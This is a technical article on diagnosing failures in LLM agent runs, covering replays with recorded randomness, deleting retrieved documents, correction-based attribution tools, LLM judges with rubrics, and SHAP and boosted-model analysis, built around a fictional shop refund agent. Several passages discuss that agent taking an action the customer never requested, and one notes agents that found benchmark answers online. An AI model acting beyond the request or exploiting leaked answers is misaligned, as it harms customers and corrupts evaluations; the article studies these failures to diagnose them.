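Mahale examines the problem with early steps on an artificial run of four steps. Each action is 0 or 1. Steps 1 and 3 are inert, meaning that they affect nothing. Step 2 is a retrieval and step 4 is a tool call, and the outcome depends equally on both:

$$y = 0.5\,a_2 + 0.5\,a_4$$

Each of the first three actions is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The tool call has the same value as the retrieval with probability 0.9 and the opposite value otherwise. In the recorded run, the actions were 0, 1, 1 and 1, so the outcome was 1.

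If the program redraws step 1 and uses fresh randomness from then on, it also redraws the retrieval and the tool call. The average outcome falls to 0.5, an effect of −0.50. Redrawing the retrieval has the same effect. Mahale proves that these two effects are equal for every possible recorded run of this chain, so no threshold on effect size can separate the inert step from the decisive one.

The alternative is to reuse the recorded randomness. A program makes each random choice by drawing a number between 0 and 1. In the recorded run, the tool call's number was 0.770, which is below 0.9, so the call copied the retrieval. If every later step keeps its recorded number, redrawing step 1 changes nothing else, so its effect is exactly zero. Redrawing the retrieval changes it to 0 half the time. The tool call then copies the 0 and the outcome falls to 0, so the retrieval's effect is still −0.50.

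Mahale then splits this total effect (TE) into a direct effect (DE) and a mediated, or indirect, effect (ME), as with the note and the reasoning earlier:

$$\mathrm{TE}(k) = E[\,y \mid \text{redraw } a_k,\ \text{reuse later random numbers}\,] - y_{\text{recorded}}$$

$$\mathrm{DE}(k) = E[\,y \mid \text{redraw } a_k,\ \text{keep later actions}\,] - y_{\text{recorded}}$$

$$\mathrm{ME}(k) = \mathrm{TE}(k) - \mathrm{DE}(k)$$

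| Step | Total effect, fresh randomness | Total effect, recorded randomness | Direct effect | Mediated effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (inert) | −0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (retrieval) | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 3 (inert) | −0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (tool call) | −0.05 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0 |

The direct effect of the retrieval relies on an unusual run, because the agent would make the recorded tool call only one time in ten after the retrieval changes to 0. Mahale suggests reporting this frequency with the effect, since a low frequency means the estimate describes something the agent would rarely do.

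Re-running with recorded randomness always gives an inert step an effect of zero, but it can also give zero to a step that mattered. In about one run in ten, the tool call's recorded number is above 0.9 and the call does the opposite of the retrieval. One of the two actions is then always 1 and the other 0, so the outcome stays at 0.5 whatever the retrieval does. The retrieval's total effect is exactly zero, although its direct effect has a size of 0.25. The effects cancel exactly only because the two actions have equal weight.

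Partial cancellation is probably more common. In Mahale's example, a retrieval supports approving an application but also leads a later check to raise a flag. In a version of the chain with opposing effects, the retrieval has a direct effect of −0.10 and a mediated effect of +0.40, for a total of +0.30. The mediated share is then 133% of the total, so the two signed effects are more informative than that percentage.

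Mahale compared the latest-step rule with choosing the step that has the largest total effect under recorded randomness. Over 60 random runs of the chain, the latest-step rule always chose the tool call, while the other method chose the retrieval 52 times. The latest-step rule helps the shop decide where to put a final check because it finds where the outcome became inevitable, while the largest total effect shows which step's action made the difference and so helps the shop decide what to repair. An explanation should state which method it uses.

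### Keeping two runs comparable

Reusing random numbers is simple with coin flips but much harder with a language model. Changing one step changes the context for later steps, which changes the model's next-token probabilities. The same random number can then select a different token even if the change had little to do with that choice.

Suppose the next token could begin an apology, a refund or a reply. The program lays the three probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws a random number in that range, and picks the token whose segment contains it.

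| Token | Recorded run | Stretch | Changed run | Stretch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apology | 0.10 | 0 to 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 to 0.30 |
| Refund | 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 to 0.80 |
| Reply | 0.40 | 0.60 to 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 to 1 |

The probability of a refund is the same in both runs, but the range of random numbers that selects it has moved. A random number of 0.20 gives a refund in the recorded run and an apology in the changed one. The two runs choose the same token only when the random number falls in that token's range in both runs, which happens 60% of the time.

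Maximal coupling does as well as any method can. It keeps the recorded token whenever that token is at least as likely as before. If the token has become less likely, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the ratio of new to old, and otherwise switches to a token that has become more likely. In the example, it always keeps an apology or a refund and keeps a reply half the time, so the runs match in 80% of cases. In general, for recorded probabilities $p_i$ and new ones $q_i$, the rate is

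$$\sum_i \min(p_i, q_i)$$

This is the method that needs the stored probabilities in Mahale's requirement R6. Mahale reports that it matched 82% of draws at every vocabulary size. Shared random numbers matched up to 63% of draws with a vocabulary of 32 tokens, but as little as 0.4% with 100,000.

Even an 82% chance of matching each token is low for a long action. If ten tokens in a row each had that chance, all ten would match only about 14% of the time. Shah considers the problem hard and leaves direct effects for later work.

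### Comparing neighbouring steps

Shah's continuations with fresh randomness allow another comparison, which needs no coupling. Redrawing step 3 shows what happens on average after recorded steps 1 and 2. Redrawing step 2 shows the same for step 1 alone. The difference between them is what recorded step 2 added. On Mahale's chain the averages are:

| Steps kept as recorded | Average outcome | Added by the last step |
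|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.95 | +0.45 |
| 1 to 3 | 0.95 | 0 |
| All four | 1.00 | +0.05 |

The retrieval now stands out, and both inert steps get zero. If the tool call reverses the retrieval's effect, the retrieval still gets +0.45 and the tool call gets −0.45, so the cancellation is visible. These differences are asymmetric Shapley values with the steps in time order, and they add up to the full change from 0.50 to the recorded outcome.

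Differences between failure rates have the drawbacks of any single order. In the failure that needed two errors, the misreading gets 0.21 and the skipped check gets 0.70, although they contributed equally. The differences are also noisier than the rates. With 50 continuations per step and failure rates near one half, the standard error of a difference is 0.10.

In the refund run, the differences are 0 for the first two steps, 0.015 for the reasoning and 0.10 for the refund. They show where chance raised the probability of failure. But they can't measure the note's effect, because the agent reads the same note in every continuation.

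### Deleting what the agent read

To measure the influence of something the agent always reads, the analyst has to remove or replace it. In *Bridge Evidence*, Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee (2026) deleted each document that a search agent read, one at a time, and let the agent continue from that step at temperature 0. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, and could search Wikipedia up to four times to answer each of 1,000 HotpotQA questions.

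In one example, the agent had to name the political party of Hawaii's sixth governor, who had passed bills on global warming. An early passage named the governor, Linda Lingle, but didn't mention her party. The agent put her name into its next search and found the party. The early passage wasn't enough to answer the question, but without it the agent would not have known whom to look up.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues compare two scores for each document. The static score is how much a model's answer improves when it reads only that document, compared with no document. The re-run score is the sum of three effects of deleting the document, each rescaled to a range from 0 to 1: a worse final answer, a less successful next search and more searches.

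Excluding runs that ended in a single turn left 23,322 pairs of scores. The rank correlation between the static and re-run scores was −0.026, so the static score was practically useless for predicting the re-run score.

| Did the document help? | Share of documents |
|---|---|
| Both the reader and the run | 1.12% |
| Only the reader | 2.18% |
| Only the run ("bridge evidence") | 35.72% |
| Neither | 60.98% |

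The 35.72% mostly follows from the first finding. Only 3.3% of the documents helped the reader at all, while 36.85% helped the run. If the two scores were unrelated, 35.63% would fall into the bridge group by chance, as Mukhopadhyay and colleagues point out. They also replaced the static score with two standard search-engine scores and kept the 9,600 cases where those two agreed. The correlation was again close to zero, and 27.16% of the documents were in the bridge group, compared with about 27.1% expected by chance.

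Noise in the re-run scores could explain part of the weak correlation, since random variation would pull it towards zero even if relevance mattered somewhat. Each score comes from one original run and one re-run, and a small change to the context can send an agent in a different direction even when the changed text is unimportant. On average, the final answers were slightly better after a deletion, so many of the individual effects may be accidental. Running several continuations per deletion, or deleting text that is certain to be irrelevant, would show how much of the effect is real.

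The researchers have separate evidence for the mechanism in the Lingle example. Names found only in irrelevant documents appeared in the agent's next search 1.5% of the time, compared with 6.1% for names that were more common in relevant documents than in irrelevant ones. However, in the full sample these useful names were no more likely to carry over from bridge documents than from documents that also helped the reader, at least when the researchers counted exact matches.

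The stored note had the largest effect on the refund, even though it contains no information about where the parcel is. Irrelevance to the customer's question is therefore a poor reason for the shop to rule out a document as a cause.

### Replacing a step with a better one

Redrawing a step shows whether the agent might have chosen a different action. Other methods test whether a better action would have prevented the failure. The two can give opposite results. If an agent misreads a date every time, redrawing that step has no effect, but correcting the date might make the run succeed.

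Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, use corrections to label failed runs by teams of agents. An analyser model, DeepSeek-R1, sees the record, any error messages and the correct answer. Starting from the first step, it proposes a small correction that should not give away the full solution. The team then continues from the corrected action. The first step at which this turns failure into success is the "decisive error":

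$$t^* = \min\{\,t : \text{the run succeeds after a correction at step } t\,\}$$

Zhang and colleagues also do the reverse, corrupting one step of a successful run and letting the team continue. If the run then fails, they label the corrupted step as the cause. They used more than 2,000 labelled runs from both procedures to train an 8-billion-parameter model to find the decisive step from the record alone. On runs held back from training, the model identified the labelled step in 58% of mathematics cases, about 36% of general tasks and 19% of programming cases.

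These labels inherit the problem with early steps. If a team succeeds in 30% of new attempts anyway, a pointless correction before the real error will appear to work 30% of the time. With five harmless steps before the error, the chance that the search stops at one of them is

$$1 - 0.7^5 = 0.83$$

AgenTracer does not compare each correction with a plain resampling of the same step. That comparison would show how much the correction itself contributed.

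*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tries three corrections for each step. A step scores 1 if at least one correction leads to success and 0 otherwise. The program keeps the successful correction that changes the least text. It repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), with rates ranging from 21.9% on hard web questions to 52.4% on school mathematics problems.

For the web and medical searches, the program had a language model read the corrected record and predict whether the run would have succeeded, instead of re-running the agent. Bonagiri and colleagues checked 30 repairs by hand for each of these two benchmarks and confirmed about 91% and 86% of them. A bigger concern is that the model proposing the corrections could see the right answer. When the answer was hidden, the repair rate on the hard web questions fell from 21.9% to about 1%. Hiding the answer didn't lower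 the repair rate on the programming tasks, which have tests that a program can run.

Having the model revise its whole answer can repair more failures than finding the faulty step. On the programming tasks, it repaired 80% of failures, compared with 41% for CausalFlow. CausalFlow's changes were smaller, which makes them more useful as explanations. But CausalFlow also required the agent to write its work as separate, labelled steps, which lowered its initial accuracy on the mathematics problems to 75%, compared with 88% for a model that answered freely.

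A successful correction doesn't show that its step was the only cause. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *DoVer* that several changes could each repair the same failure. Their system divides a run wherever the agents make a new plan, guesses what went wrong in each part, edits a plan or an instruction and continues the run from there. With one team of agents, it turned 18% to 28% of failures into successes and confirmed or refuted 30% to 60% of its guesses. The others remained unsettled. If the agents can't carry out the edited instruction, for example, a second failure is little evidence against the guess.

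*Towards Self-Improving Error Diagnosis in Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) describes ErrorProbe, a method that doesn't need full re-runs. It starts from the visible failure and works backwards through the messages that contributed to it. One model proposes causes, a second looks for evidence by running code from the record or checking stated conditions, and a third decides on the cause. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ErrorProbe found the labelled step in 42% of cases on average over three sets of runs, compared with 21% for a single reading of the whole record.

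Liu and Li (2026), in *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories*, rank evidence about a step by its strength. Signs of progress are weakest, links between pieces of information are stronger, and re-running the agent after a change is strongest. They put ErrorProbe in the strongest group, which seems too high, because running code can prove that it contains a bug but not that the bug caused the failure. The agents might have noticed the bug later or failed for another reason. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method that adds a counterfactual check to separate errors worth correcting from steps that only pass an error on.

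| Method | What it changes | What happens next | What a positive result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Agent Replay | Redraws the agent's action | The agent continues, many times | The agent could have avoided the failure from here |
| AgenTracer | Substitutes a corrected action | The agents continue | This correction, or a lucky continuation, was enough |
| CausalFlow | Substitutes up to three corrected actions | The program re-runs the work or a model predicts the outcome | At least one correction was enough, or looked like it |
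| DoVer | Edits a plan or an instruction | The agents continue | The edit is one way to repair the run |
| ErrorProbe | Nothing in the run | A model runs code and checks conditions | The step contains a real error |

### What it costs

If the shop redraws each step of a 20-step run 50 times, it needs $20 \times 50 = 1{,}000$ partial runs. Redraws at later steps need shorter runs, so a redraw at step 15 involves only the last six steps. The partial runs average 10.5 steps, which makes 10,500 steps in total, or as many as 525 complete runs.

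If the context grows evenly to 12,000 tokens, the model processes about 86 million tokens in total. At a hypothetical price of $1 per million, one explanation costs $86, excluding generated text and tools. A server that reuses its earlier computation would process only about 6 million new tokens.

Fifty continuations give a standard error of 0.07 for a failure rate near one half. This is precise enough to detect an effect of 0.70 but not to rank two steps with effects of 0.30 and 0.35.

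Searching in two rounds would take 400 partial runs instead of 1,000. The shop could first redraw only steps 1, 6, 11 and 16 to see how much each block of five steps changed the failure rate. It could then redraw the other four steps in the block with the largest change. This search can overlook a block in which one step raised the risk and another lowered it again.

| Method, for a run of 20 steps | Partial runs |
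|---|---|
| Redraw every step, 50 continuations each | 1,000 |
| Search in two rounds, 50 continuations each | 400 |
| Shapley values, 25 orders, 50 continuations per coalition | About 25,000 |
| CausalFlow, three corrections per step | Up to 60 |
| AgenTracer, one correction per step | Up to 20 |

The methods that use corrections seem to take little compute partly because they try each correction only once. Repeating each of AgenTracer's corrections 50 times would bring its total to 1,000 partial runs as well, and redrawing each step without a correction, for comparison, would double that.

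The shop's refund run has only four steps, so 200 partial runs would cover all of them. Another 50 with an empty note would be enough to detect the note's effect.

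## Explaining patterns across many runs with SHAP and InterpretML

Re-running the agent explains one conversation at a time. To find out what failed conversations have in common, the shop can turn its thousand records into a table and fit a model to it. SHAP or InterpretML can then explain that model, but this explains the agent only indirectly.

### From runs to rows

The procedure has four steps:

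1. Make each run a row and record its outcome $y$.
2. Turn the agent's behaviour into columns, such as the number of tool calls, the number of retries and the results of rubrics (written yes-or-no criteria).
3. Fit a model that predicts $y$ from the columns, and test it on runs that it hasn't seen.
4. Explain the model with SHAP, or read it directly if it is an explainable boosting machine (EBM).

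Here is the refund run as a row, with two more fictional runs:

| Customer's question | Order lookups | Retries | Refund tool called | Unrequested action | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late parcel (the refund run) | 1 | 0 | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Late parcel | 2 | 1 | No | No | 1 |
| Wrong item | 1 | 0 | Yes | No | 1 |

A program can count the lookups and retries in the log. Log-probabilities can also become columns. *AgentStop* (2026) describes a classifier that uses them, together with tool calls and their outputs, to predict whether an agent will succeed, so that a laptop can save energy by stopping a run that is likely to fail. But deciding whether the agent did something the customer hadn't asked for requires reading the conversation. For a thousand runs, a language model, known as the judge, usually does this.

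Some columns predict failure only because they contain the outcome. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, had a judge label 1,634 runs from three benchmarks. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, the judge found an "environmental barrier" in 56% of failed runs and 2% of successful ones. Much of this difference comes from the wording of the rubric, because it applied only to runs in which the agent never gave a final answer, and such runs can hardly succeed.

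The recorded outcome can also be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues found eight cases in which an agent came across the benchmark's answers online. A model fitted to such runs could learn to predict success from searches for the answers.

### Labelling runs with Docent

Docent, from the research lab Transluce, is a program for labelling and searching large collections of runs. Transluce's *Analysis Plans* describes plans made up of two kinds of operation. A query selects runs, for example all those in which the agent called the refund tool. A reading step sends each selected run, along with a prompt, to a judge. Each plan is a Python script, which a coding agent usually writes and the user can check.

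For the shop, the user could ask in the prompt whether the agent took an action that the customer hadn't requested. The user also specifies the form of the answer. According to Transluce's *Reading Steps*, this can be a choice between "match" and "no match", with an explanation that cites passages from the run. The choice goes in the column, and a person can use the citations to check it quickly.

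By default, Docent shows the judge the messages and hides everything else the shop has stored about the run, including its score. This helps because a judge that is told a run failed may search it more closely for mistakes. The messages can still reveal the outcome, for example when a customer writes back to complain. Docent can show the judge only part of a run, so the shop could leave out everything after the agent's last action.

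Writing a good rubric takes several attempts. Transluce's *Rubric Refinement* warns that judges interpret rubrics literally and inconsistently. Kapoor and colleagues started with simple questions and revised them until most rubrics were full decision trees in plain language. Transluce used to recommend a separate assistant for these revisions, but now recommends editing the prompts in the plan.

*AgentHabit* (2026), which covers agents' behaviour on everyday tasks, includes several useful rules in its judge's prompt. The judge considers one rubric at a time, cites the passage that decided the label, and ignores whether the task went well. It can also answer "N/A" when a rubric doesn't apply, such as "recovers from errors" for a run without errors. With only two labels, that run would have to share a label either with runs in which the agent fixed an error or with runs in which it failed to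 fix one.

Reading the runs can also suggest columns nobody had thought of. While using Docent on an airline benchmark, Kapoor and colleagues discovered that one agent's prompt contained examples from the test itself, which a model fitted to counts of tool calls wouldn't have revealed. They had already spent about $1,000 on that agent's runs and had to discard the results.

### Errors by the judge

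Suppose the agent really loses track of an order in 50% of failed runs and 20% of successful ones. The judge notices 80% of these mistakes and wrongly reports one in 10% of the runs without them. The labels then show

$$0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.45 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

so the difference shrinks from 30 percentage points to 21. Errors that are equally common in both groups always shrink it in this way.

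If the judge's errors depend on a run's outcome, the labels can show a difference between failed and successful runs that doesn't exist. Suppose the agent loses track of orders in 30% of both failed and successful runs, but the judge can tell which runs failed. It catches 80% of the real cases in both groups, but wrongly reports the mistake in 20% of the failed runs without it and 5% of the successful runs without it. The labelled rates are then 38% for failed runs and 27.5% for successful ones, so losing track of orders appears to cause failures.

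Kapoor and colleagues checked samples of flagged runs by hand and found that the judge was right about 87% of 49 runs for one rubric, 94% of 36 for another and all 31 for a third. They did not check how many cases the judge missed, because that would have meant reading long runs with no flag to guide them. A second model's labels agreed well with the first judge's on the one rubric they compared (a Cohen's kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), but two models can miss the same cases.

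The shop could have two people label 100 runs without seeing the outcomes, including some runs that the judge did not flag. It can then estimate how often the judge flags a run wrongly and how often it misses one, separately for failed and successful runs. Running the judge several times on the same runs shows how consistent its labels are. *Transect* (2026) describes a package for this kind of analysis that lets the user choose the judge models and the number of repeated calls.

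### The experiment by Chaduvula and colleagues

Chaduvula and colleagues used rubric labels to compare the classic attribution methods with a direct reading of the runs. They conclude that attribution gives stable explanations of single predictions but can't reliably diagnose an agent's failures, whereas rubrics can.

To test explanations of single predictions, the researchers trained two models to separate IT job adverts from other adverts. They then changed the inputs slightly and measured how similar the ranking of the most important features remained. The average rank correlation was 0.86 for a logistic regression on word frequencies and 0.61 for a small neural network. The paper's abstract mentions only the 0.86, although the neural network is more similar to a language model. Stability is also a weak test of an explanation, because a method that always ranked the words alphabetically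 would be perfectly stable without showing which words affected the prediction.

The agent data were 50 runs of o4-mini on TAU-bench Airline, where an agent handles customer requests such as changing a flight, and 33 runs of GPT-4.1 on AssistantBench. GPT-5 read each run once, without seeing its score, and decided whether the agent had violated each of six rubrics. The table shows the airline results, with percentages from the paper and counts calculated from them.

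| Rubric violated | Failed runs | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps consistent track of the situation | 10 of 19 (52.6%) | 6 of 31 (19.4%) |
| Acts in line with the request | 12 of 19 (63.2%) | 13 of 31 (41.9%) |
| Follows a coherent plan | 4 of 19 (21.1%) | 4 of 31 (12.9%) |
| Notices and recovers from errors | 13 of 19 (68.4%) | 21 of 31 (67.7%) |
| Chooses suitable tools | 5 of 19 (26.3%) | 9 of 31 (29.0%) |
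| Makes valid tool calls | 6 of 19 (31.6%) | 14 of 31 (45.2%) |

Inconsistent state tracking, the first row, was 2.7 times as common in failed runs as in successful ones. On AssistantBench, the judge found a poor choice of tool in 48% of failed runs and in no successful run. Chaduvula and colleagues write that the airline agent's errors accumulated gradually, while one wrong choice could cause the web agent to fail.

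Chaduvula and colleagues reduced each run to its six labels, fitted a logistic regression to predict success from them, and used SHAP to explain the model's predictions. State tracking was among the labels with the widest spread of SHAP values. The researchers found these values useful for summarizing many runs, but not for showing where or how a particular run went wrong.

### What SHAP could have found

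That result was certain before the experiment began. If SHAP treats the columns as independent and works in log-odds, the score of column $j$ in a logistic regression is

$$\phi_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

where $\beta_j$ is the column's coefficient, $x_j$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and $\bar{x}_j$ is the column's average. Suppose state tracking were the only column. Its coefficient would be −1.53 and its average 0.32, so every run with a violation would score −1.04 and every run without one +0.49. With six yes-or-no columns there are at most 64 different rows, and two runs with the same labels get identical explanations, even if one agent lost track of a booking at step 3 and the other at step 20.

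Chaduvula and colleagues never ran SHAP on an agent's context or steps. Their general conclusion about attribution therefore rests on an argument and on this one design, which removed all information about where in a run something happened. Methods that score passages and steps, such as the temporal gains and redraws described earlier, have mixed results, but they can point to a place in the run.

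The comparison also favours the rubrics because GPT-5 read the whole run, while SHAP received only GPT-5's six answers. Nobody had marked the true cause of each failure, so the paper provides no measure of how often the rubrics identified it.

### Small numbers and a missing three runs

The strongest airline result comes from 16 runs with inconsistent state tracking, 10 of which failed. Fisher's exact test calculates how often a contrast this unusual would arise if violations and failures were unrelated. It gives $p \approx 0.027$. That would normally count as significant, but the judge applied six rubrics, and the more rubrics there are, the likelier it is that one will stand out by luck. The usual correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to

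$$\frac{0.05}{6} \approx 0.008$$

and the result doesn't meet it. State tracking is a reasonable suspect, and a second set of runs would be needed to confirm it.

The paper's counts also disagree, since the percentages fit 19 failures and 31 successes but another table lists 22 failures and 28 successes. The public leaderboard *TAU-bench Airline* shows a single run of the benchmark by o4-mini with the same accuracy (56%, or 28 of 50) and cost ($11.36) as the paper. So the outcomes behind the percentages may be wrong for at least three runs.

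Mislabeling even three runs can change the result in a sample this small. If three failed runs were counted as successes and none had a state-tracking violation, the correct figures are violations in 10 of 22 failed runs and 6 of 28 successful ones, with $p \approx 0.13$. If all three had a violation, the figures are 13 of 22 and 3 of 28, with $p \approx 0.0005$, and the result easily survives the correction. We can't tell from the published numbers which case is closer to the truth.

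Chaduvula and colleagues state in their abstract that inconsistent state tracking reduces the probability of success by 49%. That figure is relative. The success rate was 37.5% (6 in 16) with a violation and 73.5% (25 in 34) without one, a difference of 36 percentage points. "Reduces" is too strong, because nobody intervened on the agent's state tracking, and they say in their limitations section that the method mainly supports conclusions about correlation.

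The AssistantBench results are weaker still. Only two of the 33 runs succeeded. (The paper also reports an accuracy of 17.39%, probably because the benchmark gives partial credit.) The judge found poor tool choice in 15 runs, all of them failures. If those 15 violations had been spread over the 33 runs at random, both successful runs would have escaped them with probability

$$\frac{18}{33} \times \frac{17}{32} = 0.29$$

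This is little support for calling tool choice decisive.

Invalid tool calls were more common in successful airline runs, and Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that such errors are minor and recoverable. That may be true, but the 14-point difference is only about one standard error.

### Hard tasks look like bad behaviour

Even with thousands of runs, a column can predict failure because it marks the difficult tasks. Suppose the shop's thousand conversations look like this:

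| Question | Order lookups | Conversations | Successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Three or more | 50 | 48 (96%) |
| Easy | Fewer | 450 | 405 (90%) |
| Hard | Three or more | 400 | 200 (50%) |
| Hard | Fewer | 100 | 40 (40%) |

On both easy and hard questions, the agent succeeds more often when it makes extra lookups. Overall, though, it succeeds in 55% of conversations with three or more lookups and 81% of those with fewer. This is only because it makes most of the extra lookups when the question is hard. A model without a column for difficulty would give extra lookups a negative score, and the manager might limit them.

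In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) show how large this problem can be. They use data in which the same agent attempted the same task several times. In one example, an agent solved one programming task in nine of ten attempts and another in one of ten. A predictor that uses only these two rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 runs. It gives every run of a task the same score, so its AUROC within each task is 0.50, which is chance.

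The same thing happens on a large scale. AUROC compares pairs of runs, one failed and one successful, so the overall value is a weighted average:

$$A_{\text{pooled}} = w\,A_{\text{within}} + (1-w)\,A_{\text{across}}$$

Here $w$ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same agent and task. In the datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, $w$ was below 0.07%, so the pooled value gives almost no information about runs of the same task. On 80,036 coding runs, a predictor using only each agent's failure rate on each task reached a pooled value of 0.945. A model given the first five turns of each run reached 0.69 overall but only 0.54 within tasks. Given the first 20 turns, it reached 0.75 overall and 0.65 within tasks.

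*What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also reports that success can be predicted well from the task alone. Boosted decision trees reached an AUROC of 0.863 using only features of the software, the prompt and the correct solution.

Mixing different agents in one table can be just as misleading. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an analysis of 9,374 coding runs by Mehtiyev and Assunção, which found that any one agent's failed runs tended to be longer than its successful ones. The relationship often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. If the shop changed models in June, it should therefore analyse the runs before and after June separately, or at least add a column for the model.

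Chaduvula and colleagues' airline data can't separate the effect of the agent's behaviour from the effect of task difficulty, because the agent attempted each task only once. Requests that involve several bookings may be both harder to complete and harder to keep track of. State-tracking violations would then be more common in failed runs even if they didn't cause the failures.

### Comparing runs of the same task

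The most direct remedy is to run the agent several times on each task and compare the failed runs with the successful ones. In Docent, a query can select a successful and a failed run of the same task, and a judge can describe the main differences. The shop can't rerun a conversation with a real customer, but it can replay a sample of conversations with simulated customers and tools.

Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails contribute nothing to this comparison. If the agent solves a task with probability $q$, the chance of seeing both outcomes in $r$ attempts is

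$$1 - q^r - (1-q)^r$$

For $q = 0.8$, the probability of mixed outcomes is 32% with two attempts and 67% with five. In the three main datasets of Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, 22% to 28% of agent-task pairs had mixed outcomes.

When the shop tests its model, it should put all runs of the same task in either the fitting data or the test data. Otherwise the model can recognise a task from the fitting data and appear to have learned something about behaviour.

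The shop can also give the model each task's difficulty as an input, measured by the success rate on that task in a separate batch of runs. The rate should not come from the other runs in the same table, because it would then reveal each run's outcome. If the agent solved a task in five of ten attempts, for example, the rate would be 5/9 for each failed run and 4/9 for each successful one.

There may not be much left to explain after controlling for task difficulty. On a dataset covering 17 models, features of complete runs gave an AUROC of 0.73 overall and 0.59 within tasks. But these features were mostly counts, message lengths and word frequencies. Rubric labels might do better, but nobody seems to have tested them the same way.

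### An explainable boosting machine for runs

An EBM could replace both the logistic regression and SHAP, because its own terms explain its predictions. No one appears to have published an EBM fitted to agent runs. The closest work is probably *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?*, in which boosted trees did much better than logistic regression (0.863 against 0.750). This suggests that nonlinear effects or interactions between features matter for predicting an agent's success, at least when the features describe the task.

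With InterpretML, the code could look like this:

```python
from interpret import show
from interpret.glassbox import ExplainableBoostingClassifier

ebm = ExplainableBoostingClassifier(interactions=3, max_bins=8)
ebm.fit(
    train[columns],
    train["success"],
    init_score=train["task_log_odds"],
)
show(ebm.explain_global())
```

`interactions=3` allows three pair terms, and `max_bins=8` keeps the curves coarse, which suits a small table. The `init_score` is each task's log-odds of success, calculated from the separate batch of runs. The EBM starts from that score and learns only what the other columns add. The shop has to supply `init_score` again when it makes predictions.

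A logistic regression gives each column a single coefficient, so every extra lookup changes the log-odds by the same amount, whereas an EBM can learn a curve. In the shop's data, the EBM's term for lookups might be −1.1 for no lookups, +0.4 for two and −0.7 for four or more. If the rest of the log-odds add up to 1.11, the success rates are 50%, 82% and 60%. A logistic regression on the same data could give lookups a coefficient close to zero. From the curve, the manager would see that the agent should look up the order, and that conversations with many lookups are worth checking.

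An EBM's curve for a yes-or-no column has only two points, so it offers no advantage over a coefficient. On Chaduvula and colleagues' six labels, an EBM could add only terms for pairs of labels.

The stored notes and the refund tool show what a pair term looks like. In the shop's earlier test, the success rate fell to 0.60 only when the agent had both. If each combination has the same number of runs and the EBM fits the rates exactly, its intercept is 1.111 and its terms are:

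| Available | Success rate | Notes term | Refund-tool term | Pair term | Total log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.80 | +0.215 | +0.275 | −0.215 | 1.386 |
| Notes | 0.80 | −0.215 | +0.275 | +0.215 | 1.386 |
| Refund tool | 0.78 | +0.215 | −0.275 | +0.215 | 1.266 |
| Both | 0.60 | −0.215 | −0.275 | −0.215 | 0.406 |

The pair term is negative for "both", as expected, but also for "neither". The negative value for "neither" results from centring, because the single terms add up to too high a total for the agent with neither part and the pair term lowers it. The manager should therefore compare the totals for the four combinations, which InterpretML's plot of the pair term does not show on its own.

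### How many runs it takes

The number depends on the size of the effect. For the pair above, the interaction in log-odds is

$$0.405 - 1.386 - 1.266 + 1.386 = -0.861$$

With $n$ runs of each combination $c$, which has success rate $p_c$, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{c} \frac{1}{n\,p_c\,(1-p_c)}} = \sqrt{\frac{22.5}{n}}$$

The interaction is twice its standard error when $n$ is about 120, or nearly 500 runs in total. An 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level requires about 950 runs. These figures apply only if the shop chose the pair of columns beforehand. Twenty columns form 190 pairs, so an EBM that searches all of them needs more data to avoid picking up interactions that arise by chance.

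The same kind of calculation gives rough figures for other goals, again with an 80% chance of detection where that applies:

| Goal | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| Confirm a contrast of 53% against 19%, corrected for six rubrics | About 100 |
| Confirm a contrast of 35% against 20%, corrected for six rubrics | About 460 |
| Estimate a five-level curve to within a standard error of 0.25 per level, at 80% success | About 500 |
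| Detect the interaction between notes and refund tool | About 950 |

The first row applies only if the true contrast for state tracking is as large as the one Chaduvula and colleagues measured. The true contrast is probably smaller, because the largest of six results tends to be partly luck.

Repeated runs of one task also count for less than runs of different tasks. If a share $\rho$ of the variation in outcomes lies between tasks, then for any column that describes the task, $N$ runs with $J$ attempts per task are worth only

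$$\frac{N}{1 + (J-1)\rho}$$

independent runs. In the dataset with 17 models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that about 70% of the variation lay between combinations of model and task. With $\rho = 0.7$ and ten attempts per task, a thousand runs are worth about 137. Comparisons within a task don't suffer this loss. InterpretML draws error bars by refitting the model on different subsets of the rows, and these bars will be too narrow if it treats repeated attempts as unrelated.

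### From a pattern to a change

Suppose the EBM shows that conversations in which the agent reads a stored note fail more often, even after the shop accounts for the kind of question. The agent may read notes mainly for customers who have complained before, so reading the notes may not cause the failures. Kapoor and colleagues also point out that fixing a failure that a judge has labelled might make the run succeed, or might only expose the next error. To find out, they would have had to restart the agents from the point of failure with the error corrected, which was beyond their budget.

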